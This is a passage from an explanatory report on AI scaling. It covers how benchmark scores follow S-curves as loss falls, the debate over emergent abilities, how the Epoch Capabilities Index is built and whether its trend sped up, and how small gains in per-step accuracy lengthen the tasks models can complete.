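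Larger models may also have little left to gain on less obscure facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models had stored 95–98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. On these facts, more inference compute helps much more than extra storage could.

### Do larger models also gain in reasoning?

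Some of what models learn late might be noise rather than facts or reasoning. Noise can explain only a little of the falling loss, because unpredictable text contributes to the loss that no model can eliminate, except for strings that repeat often enough to memorize. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence about which tokens improve. It compares two ways of setting a model's initial parameters and ranks tokens by difficulty. The better method helped most on fairly hard tokens, which required context and reasoning. The hardest tokens were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict. This comparison isn't between model sizes, so larger models might improve on different tokens.

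Whether scale favors facts or reasoning also depends on whether the compute goes into more parameters or more data. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at a range of compute budgets. For the same compute, knowledge questions favored larger models trained on less data, while code, which they used as a proxy for reasoning, favored smaller models trained on more. At the smallest budget, where they varied the mix of training text, the difference remained even when knowledge and code made up equal shares. They suspect this is because facts are harder to compress than code.

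Li found that newer models knew no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. But Li also cites research in which capability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months, and attributes this improvement to reasoning and other procedural skills. So when a larger new model reasons better than a smaller old one, some of the gain may come from better data and methods rather than scale.

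None of these studies measures how much a use of a newly learned skill is worth, which determines whether returns are constant in the quantization model. In the example with a threshold of 1.5, returns could stay constant even if 95% of the uses of new skills had no value, as long as the other 5% were worth 30 times as much as a typical use of the skills learned one step earlier.

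## Why do scores on a single benchmark speed up and then level off?

Most people judge AI progress by benchmark scores rather than loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A percentage can't exceed 100%, so the score can't keep rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. It usually follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, steepens and levels off at a ceiling.

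### Steady ability, uneven scores

The S-shape appears even when the underlying ability rises steadily. Suppose a model's ability, x, goes up by exactly one unit per tenfold increase in compute, and its score follows the logistic curve, the most common sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

| Compute, relative to the start | Ability | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | – |
| 10 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
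| 100 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Progress would appear to be accelerating to someone who saw only the first three rows, and stalling to someone who saw only the last three.

Scores speed up and then level off because a typical benchmark has many questions of medium difficulty and only a few that are very easy or very hard. Extra ability helps most on questions near the model's current level, so the score rises fastest when the model reaches the medium questions. If all the questions were about equally hard, the score would rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of ability. If their difficulty were spread evenly, as in Li's test of obscure facts, the score would rise in nearly a straight line until the model could answer the hardest questions.

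Researchers can correct for the bend by comparing odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the logistic curve, each unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.7, so going from 88% to 95% is about the same improvement as going from 27% to 50%. This correction works only if the logistic curve fits the test, which is hard to establish from one benchmark. That is part of the reason researchers combine several.

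### From loss to accuracy

An S-shaped curve also follows from the scaling laws for loss. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) derived accuracy from the loss on each token, and Fogelson and colleagues extended the derivation to training compute.

Take a question whose answer is T tokens long, and count the answer as right only if every token is right. Since loss is a negative logarithm, a model with a reducible loss of L gives each correct token a probability of about e^−L. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all T right is

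accuracy ≈ (e^−L)^T = e^(−T × L)

With the scaling law L = A × C^−α, this becomes

accuracy ≈ exp(−T × A × C^−α)

This is a Gompertz curve, a slightly lopsided sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 and starts from a reducible loss of 0.30.

| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Accuracy, 1-token answer | Accuracy, 10-token answer | Accuracy, 50-token answer |
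|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 74% | 5% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.210 | 81% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.148 | 86% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 90% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.073 | 93% | 48% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 95% | 60% | 7.8% |

The loss is the same in every column, but the scores follow a different pattern for each answer length. On one-token answers, progress slows from the start. On ten-token answers, it speeds up and then begins to slow. On fifty-token answers, the score appears almost flat for three orders of magnitude of compute and then rises sharply.

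The curve is steepest at an accuracy of 37%, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 points. Longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper on this scale. Near the ceiling, the error rate is roughly T × L, so each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining errors, the same share it removes from the reducible loss. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 3 million times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the number of nines in a model's reliability still rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, even as accuracy flattens.

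The derivation assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. It also assumes that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, but a model that reasons step by step can notice a mistake and correct it. The formula therefore explains the general shape of the curve better than it predicts any particular score.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

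Before this derivation, many researchers took sudden rises in scores as evidence that scale produced new abilities without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models lack it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

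A flat stretch in benchmark scores can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change to either, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could hide gradual progress. They found that loss on six of the tasks was already improving while scores were still near chance. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right.

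Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scoring explained these cases too. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Under the second, a model's confidence in the right answer can rise from 5% to 30% without improving its score. When they switched to a metric that uses the probabilities directly, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. They also rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and progress became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance on the original metric.

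Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

More recent experiments have found real jumps, but within individual training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size that differed only in random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at each size from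 160 million parameters up, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model had learned something discrete and that the scoring didn't cause the jump.

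Scale seems to change the odds of such a jump gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that training runs at the same model size can split into those that master a task and those that fail. The share that succeed rises continuously as models grow, but a researcher who trains only one model per size may see a sudden breakthrough. These breakthroughs appeared even when performance was measured by loss rather than accuracy.

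All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the jumps in the early results, but small models also acquire some individual skills abruptly. Neither kind of jump is good evidence that returns to compute are growing. A benchmark that covers many skills averages over the jumps, much as total loss does in the quantization model. But someone who needs one particular skill may still have little warning before models acquire it.

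### How well do S-curves fit real models?

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most controlled of the recent tests. The team ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They found that, for a fixed ratio of training data to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law in compute. This is the same formula as above, with T and A merged into one fitted number. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

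Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of larger models. The average error was 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In a separate comparison, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss was off by 4 to 5 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct formula, because errors in the two steps compounded. The results support the S-shape but don't confirm the token-by-token explanation for it, and Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why the formula works.

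The curve was tested only on models that used less than seven times as much compute as the largest model used to fit it. That is under one order of magnitude, while forecasts like Aschenbrenner's extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. The curve also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4, an older collection of web text, stayed near chance on code and math across the whole range of compute.

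In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget after all later training. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. They fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, rather than the average, so the curve describes what good developers achieve without depending on one lucky or contaminated result. For a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

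They then tested whether curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models that fell below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. The main exception was competition math, where the curve kept moving up. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on hard math problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Compute therefore predicted scores fairly well on knowledge tests, while new training methods took small models almost to the top of the curve in math.

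These models differ in many ways besides compute, so the sigmoid shows what developers have achieved at each compute budget rather than the effect of compute alone. Gains from reinforcement learning also shift the curve upward.

### Is there a wall on MMLU-Pro?

Shukla argued in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025) that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. He drew a sigmoid through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90%, his stand-in for AGI, at about 10^25 operations, where it is rising at 12 points per tenfold increase. The rate falls to 3 points at 10^26 and below 1 point beyond 10^27. He concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI.

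The ceiling accounts for nearly all of this decline. Suppose the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the score is rising at Shukla's 12 points per tenfold increase when it reaches 90%, the rate falls to 3.7 points with ten times the compute and 1.0 with a hundred times. This is almost exactly the decline he describes, even though ability in this example is still rising at the same rate.

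Shukla's estimate of one or two points per tenfold increase in compute may still be about right, although he uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, which is the Chinchilla exponent for parameters. With the compute exponent of 0.154, the accuracy formula gives a model that starts at 90% gains of 2.9, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 points from the next five tenfold increases, an average of 1.7. The same formula gives a gain of 13 points for a model that starts at 36%. An unchanged scaling law therefore predicts gains of only one or two points for a model that is already at 90%.

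This doesn't prove that ability is still rising steadily. Shukla assumed a sigmoid and fitted it to two models, so both the flattening and the steady progress underneath were built into the curve. Real scores near the ceiling can't prove it either, because steady and slowing progress would look almost the same there. Faulty questions make the two even harder to tell apart, and Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled items. If 5% of a test's questions had wrong answer keys, a model scoring 90% could gain only about five more points by answering correctly, and half of its apparent errors might be correct answers.

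His use of a 90% score on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI is the weaker part of the argument. By his own curve, the best models of 2025 had already reached about that score, yet he doesn't regard them as AGI. This suggests that the score is a poor sign of AGI, but it has no bearing on how much more compute would help.

### The opposite picture on ARC-AGI

While scores on older tests were leveling off, scores on the ARC-AGI tests rose quickly. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

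Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments, rose even faster. When it launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, while humans could solve every environment, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These are gains over time, and more training compute can explain only part of them. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, training compute grew about elevenfold in the 18 months between the two ARC-AGI-2 results. At the rate in the table at the start of this section, one unit of ability per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add about one unit, but going from 3% to 95.8% on the logistic curve takes 6.6. Scores on these tests may rise more steeply with ability than that curve does, because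 many of the tasks are similar in difficulty. But over the same period, developers also expanded reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and improved the software around them.

The software used to test a model can raise its score without additional training compute. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard setup.

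## Do indices built from many benchmarks show steady gains?

A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability, so researchers track longer trends with indices that combine many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which the AI Futures Project assumes constant returns.

### How overlapping tests become one scale

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI by modeling the score of model m on benchmark b as

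score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steeper when its questions are more similar in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers know only the scores, and they search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The fit used no information about compute or release dates, so it doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line with either. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

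Suppose that model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | – |
| B | 80% | 10% |
| C | – | 60% |

Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a test:

C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. On the easy test, A is 8.5 points below the test's difficulty and B is 13.9 above it, so B leads A by 22 points. On the hard test, B is 22.0 points below the difficulty and C is 4.1 above it, so C leads B by 26 points. If A's capability is 100, B's is 122 and C's is 148, even though A and C have no test in common. By the same formula, A would get about 1% on the hard test and C would get 98% on the easy one.

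But if the hard test has a slope of 0.2, C leads B by only 13 points, so the same four scores imply shrinking gains (22 points, then 13) instead of growing ones (22, then 26). C's score on the easy test would settle which is right, because it would be 98% if gains grow and 94% if they shrink. The real index has far more overlap between tests, which helps in estimating the slopes. Still, comparing gains at very different levels of capability depends partly on small differences near a benchmark's ceiling, where a few wrong answer keys could change the result.

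Real slopes differ even more than in this example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must therefore climb about 35 points on the index for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI.

### How much does one number capture?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes what a model can do. Their formula nevertheless explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

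Newer models are also uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page that collects one researcher's work, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. Astra scored 170 on math benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between math and software equals about five months of progress.

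*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had earlier found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation among publicly available models on standard benchmarks. Within each model family, these combinations rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got more from the same compute than others. This is early evidence for constant returns within a family, though the models studied predate reasoning models, and the best models now score nearly the maximum on the benchmarks used.

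### How many points does a tenfold increase in compute add?

Ho and colleagues plotted their capability scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points lay roughly along a straight line, as expected if each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. But the slope overstates the effect of compute, because newer models usually have both more compute and better training methods.

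They therefore estimated the effect of compute within three families of Meta's open models, where the training method stays about the same. They fitted

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the method. A tenfold increase in compute adds k × 2.3 units on the paper's scale, and one of those units equals about 24 points on the public index.

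| Family | k | Index points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 |

The average is about 9 points. The newest and most capable family has the lowest return, as one would expect if returns were shrinking. But each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which they can't explain.

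Scores for individual models are noisy. In data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores one point lower than the 13-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 scores 115 at 8 billion parameters, 125 at 70 billion and 129 at 405 billion. Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls from 11 points to 5. Some decline is expected when a developer enlarges a model without adding data. The drop could also easily be noise, because the 90% intervals for the two larger models are six or seven points wide and overlap.

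Compute predicts the index score poorly across model families. The table combines these index scores with compute estimates from an earlier Epoch AI analysis.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
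| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by 7 points with about a sixth of the compute. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, or half an order of magnitude more, and scored 24 points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for fewer than 5 of those points. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower. These compute figures are rough, and the one for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but errors of that size don't account for a 24-point gain.

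Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 index points, with a range of about 2 to 12 points. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates from the three families range from no change to a 50-fold fall. The range is wide mostly because k is uncertain. If k is lower, compute explains less of the observed progress and better methods must explain more.

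Ho and colleagues' central figures are consistent with each other. Training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude adds 9 points, so compute adds about 6 points a year. Better methods add another 7, and the total of 13 matches the yearly gain of about 13 points by the best models in their data. However, the calculation assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers is a known exception.

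### The speed-up in 2024

The best score on the index has been rising faster since about April 2024. Epoch AI's earlier analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to those records and estimated from the data where the lines met. They met on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

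The data favor a bend over a single straight line, but not overwhelmingly. The two-line fit scored better than the single line in 80–90% of the random resamples, depending on the criterion. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

The slow early period also depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is 7 points higher than that of GPT-3.5, released a year earlier. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 nearly a year later, by less than one point. A higher or lower score for GPT-4 would change how sudden the later speed-up looks, and the score's 90% interval in that analysis is 18 points wide.

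Ho and colleagues found a similar bend in spring 2024, with a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under their twofold threshold for detecting one. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and as often as 54% under some conditions, so their result on its own is weak evidence of a speed-up.

### Eight curves and four measures

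Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a harder test than finding which curve best fits all the data. Denain and Barry fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted later ones, then added one more result to the earlier data and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

They compared eight shapes:

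- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with a bend if the data called for one
- a line that steepens logarithmically
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date

They applied these to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon measured by the AI testing group METR, an index built from math benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

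Progress sped up on the first three measures. Across those measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the test can't distinguish a one-time change of pace from continuous acceleration. The researchers found that progress had sped up both among record-setting models and among the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

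On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best, with no sign of a speed-up. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, whereas developers have recently been training them under different conditions. There may also be too little data to show a speed-up, because the results include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

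The three measures that sped up aren't independent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that several of the math benchmarks are also part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three measures also lean towards math and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Agreement among the three is therefore good evidence of faster progress on such tasks, but weaker evidence of faster progress in general. It could also be partly due to similarities in how people build the tests.

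### The Mythos jump

In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Epoch AI's method to build a capability trend, which seemed to show a much sharper speed-up. The trend drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its points aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's.

Anthropic fitted two lines to its own record-setting models and tried placing the bend, where the lines meet, at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The range is wide because a later bend leaves fewer models to determine the new slope. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

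That score is uncertain too, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were near its level. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It attributes the gains it could identify to research its staff did without much help from AI, and says it doesn't know whether the faster trend will continue.

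Claude Opus 4.7, released later that month, was back on the old trend. According to Anthropic's report on that model, a line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, within the usual error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview either.

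The Opus results show that Anthropic's next releases didn't continue at the steeper pace, but they don't erase the jump, because Mythos Preview still scored higher than both Opus models. The jump is also weak evidence about returns to compute, because Anthropic's explanation of it doesn't include how much compute the model used. If Anthropic's points were the same size as Epoch AI's, about four times the expected effective compute would be enough to produce a 5.8-point jump, at the usual 9 points per tenfold increase.

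Record scores on the public index stayed close to a straight line during these months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. The record can stay on trend even when one company makes a large jump, if a competitor is already near the same level.

### Scores since then, and a new method

Epoch AI fitted its September trend to reasoning models released up to June 2026. Extending the trend to mid-September gave a predicted best score of 165.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in late October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Progress per year has therefore stayed roughly constant at the higher rate since reasoning models appeared.

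Fable 5.1 had scored 164 in September, so its score rose by 2 points in about five weeks without a new release. Epoch AI says scores can shift when it adds models and benchmark results, because it fits all the data together. Two points equals nearly two months of progress at the frontier, so small differences between models on the index don't mean much.

On 4 November, Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian version of the index. The new version keeps the formula linking capability, difficulty and slope, but estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best fit. It also assumes that scores vary less by chance near 0% and 100%. For a model that should score 98%, the expected noise is about 28% of the noise at 50%. In the three-model example, the difference between 98% and 94% on the easy test would therefore count for more in deciding whether gains are growing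 or shrinking. This makes better use of the data, provided that the benchmarks' answer keys are correct.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organization's standard for an employee. A high index score shows that a model does well on benchmarks, but a gain of a given number of points may correspond to a larger or smaller improvement in actual work.

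### Why faster yearly progress doesn't show higher returns

All eight curves in the April 2026 test have time on the horizontal axis. To turn points per year into points per tenfold increase in compute, one must know how fast effective compute grew:

points per year = points per tenfold increase × orders of magnitude per year

Two explanations fit the observed speed-up equally well. The first is that effective compute has grown faster, while each tenfold increase in it has kept adding 9.2 points, the average from the LLaMA families. The second is that each tenfold increase has added more points over time, while effective compute has grown at a steady 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, which combines fivefold growth in physical compute with a sixfold gain in efficiency.

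| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gain per year | 8.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Growth in effective compute, if returns were constant | 0.9 orders of magnitude a year | 1.7 orders of magnitude a year |
| Gain per tenfold increase, if growth was constant | 5.6 points | 10.3 points |

If returns to compute stayed constant, efficiency gains must have sped up from about 1.6-fold a year to nearly tenfold. This is plausible, because tenfold is also Anson Ho's best guess for the current rate and reasoning models were a large change in method. The other possibility is that the return to compute nearly doubled. A mixture of the two would fit just as well.

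The answer also depends on which compute one counts. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 score 143, 147 and 150 on the index, and according to SemiAnalysis they share a pretrained base. To measure the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, one would have to count the reinforcement learning and inference compute behind those 7 points.

To tell the two histories apart, researchers would need reasoning models trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. The estimate of 9 points comes from three LLaMA families without reasoning training, so it can't show whether the gain from compute changed when reasoning models arrived.

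## Can small gains in accuracy produce large gains in the length of tasks completed?

Most benchmarks consist of short questions, on which a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial. On a task with hundreds of steps, the same rise can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding, because one mistake can ruin the result. Benchmarks of short questions may therefore understate how much a tenfold increase in compute improves capability.

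### How errors compound

As with answers many tokens long, suppose that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p then has a p^N chance of completing N steps. Setting this to 50% gives the number of steps the model completes half the time:

N = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
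| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When errors are rare, N is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task.

How much extra compute lengthens tasks depends on how fast errors fall. The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, an early version of the argument, assumed that each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy per step by the same amount. If that amount were 3 percentage points, accuracy could go from 90% to 93%, 96% and 99%, and task length from 7 steps to 10, 17 and 69. But the next increase would take accuracy above 100%, so the pattern can't last.

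It is more realistic to assume that the error rate per step falls by about 30% per tenfold increase in compute, as reducible loss does in the Chinchilla fit. The table starts from an error rate of 1%.

| Compute, relative to the start | Accuracy per step | Points gained | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | – | 69 |
| 10 | 99.30% | 0.30 | 98 |
| 100 | 99.51% | 0.21 | 141 |
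| 1,000 | 99.65% | 0.15 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 99.76% | 0.10 | 286 |
| 100,000 | 99.83% | 0.07 | 408 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds less accuracy than the one before but multiplies task length by the same factor, about 1.4. The first increase adds about 30 steps and the fifth adds about 120. Returns therefore shrink when measured in accuracy, grow in steps, and stay constant in doublings of task length.

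Task length in this example grows exponentially with the number of orders of magnitude of compute, which is the same as growing in proportion to compute to the power 0.154. Doubling the length takes 90 times the compute, and a hundred thousand times the compute makes tasks only six times as long.

The length of tasks that models can complete has grown much faster than the formula predicts. If effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the formula gives a 1.7-fold yearly increase. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling about every 131 days since 2023, or nearly sevenfold a year. Either errors per step have fallen much faster than the loss, or models have improved in ways the formula leaves out.

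### Adding numbers for as long as possible

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that task length can keep doubling while accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while task length grows exponentially.

They tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

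The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step. Larger models lasted longer, an improvement that a one-step test would have missed almost entirely. The improvement showed no sign of shrinking, but the team tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

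Thinking before answering made a much bigger difference. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers when they received all the words at once. Among models that did reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If the compounding formula applied, Claude would have been right on 99.95% of steps and GPT-5 on 99.99%, a difference too small to see on an ordinary benchmark.

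Accuracy per step also fell as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but got worse when it did. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning makes models aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation, or because the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the record.

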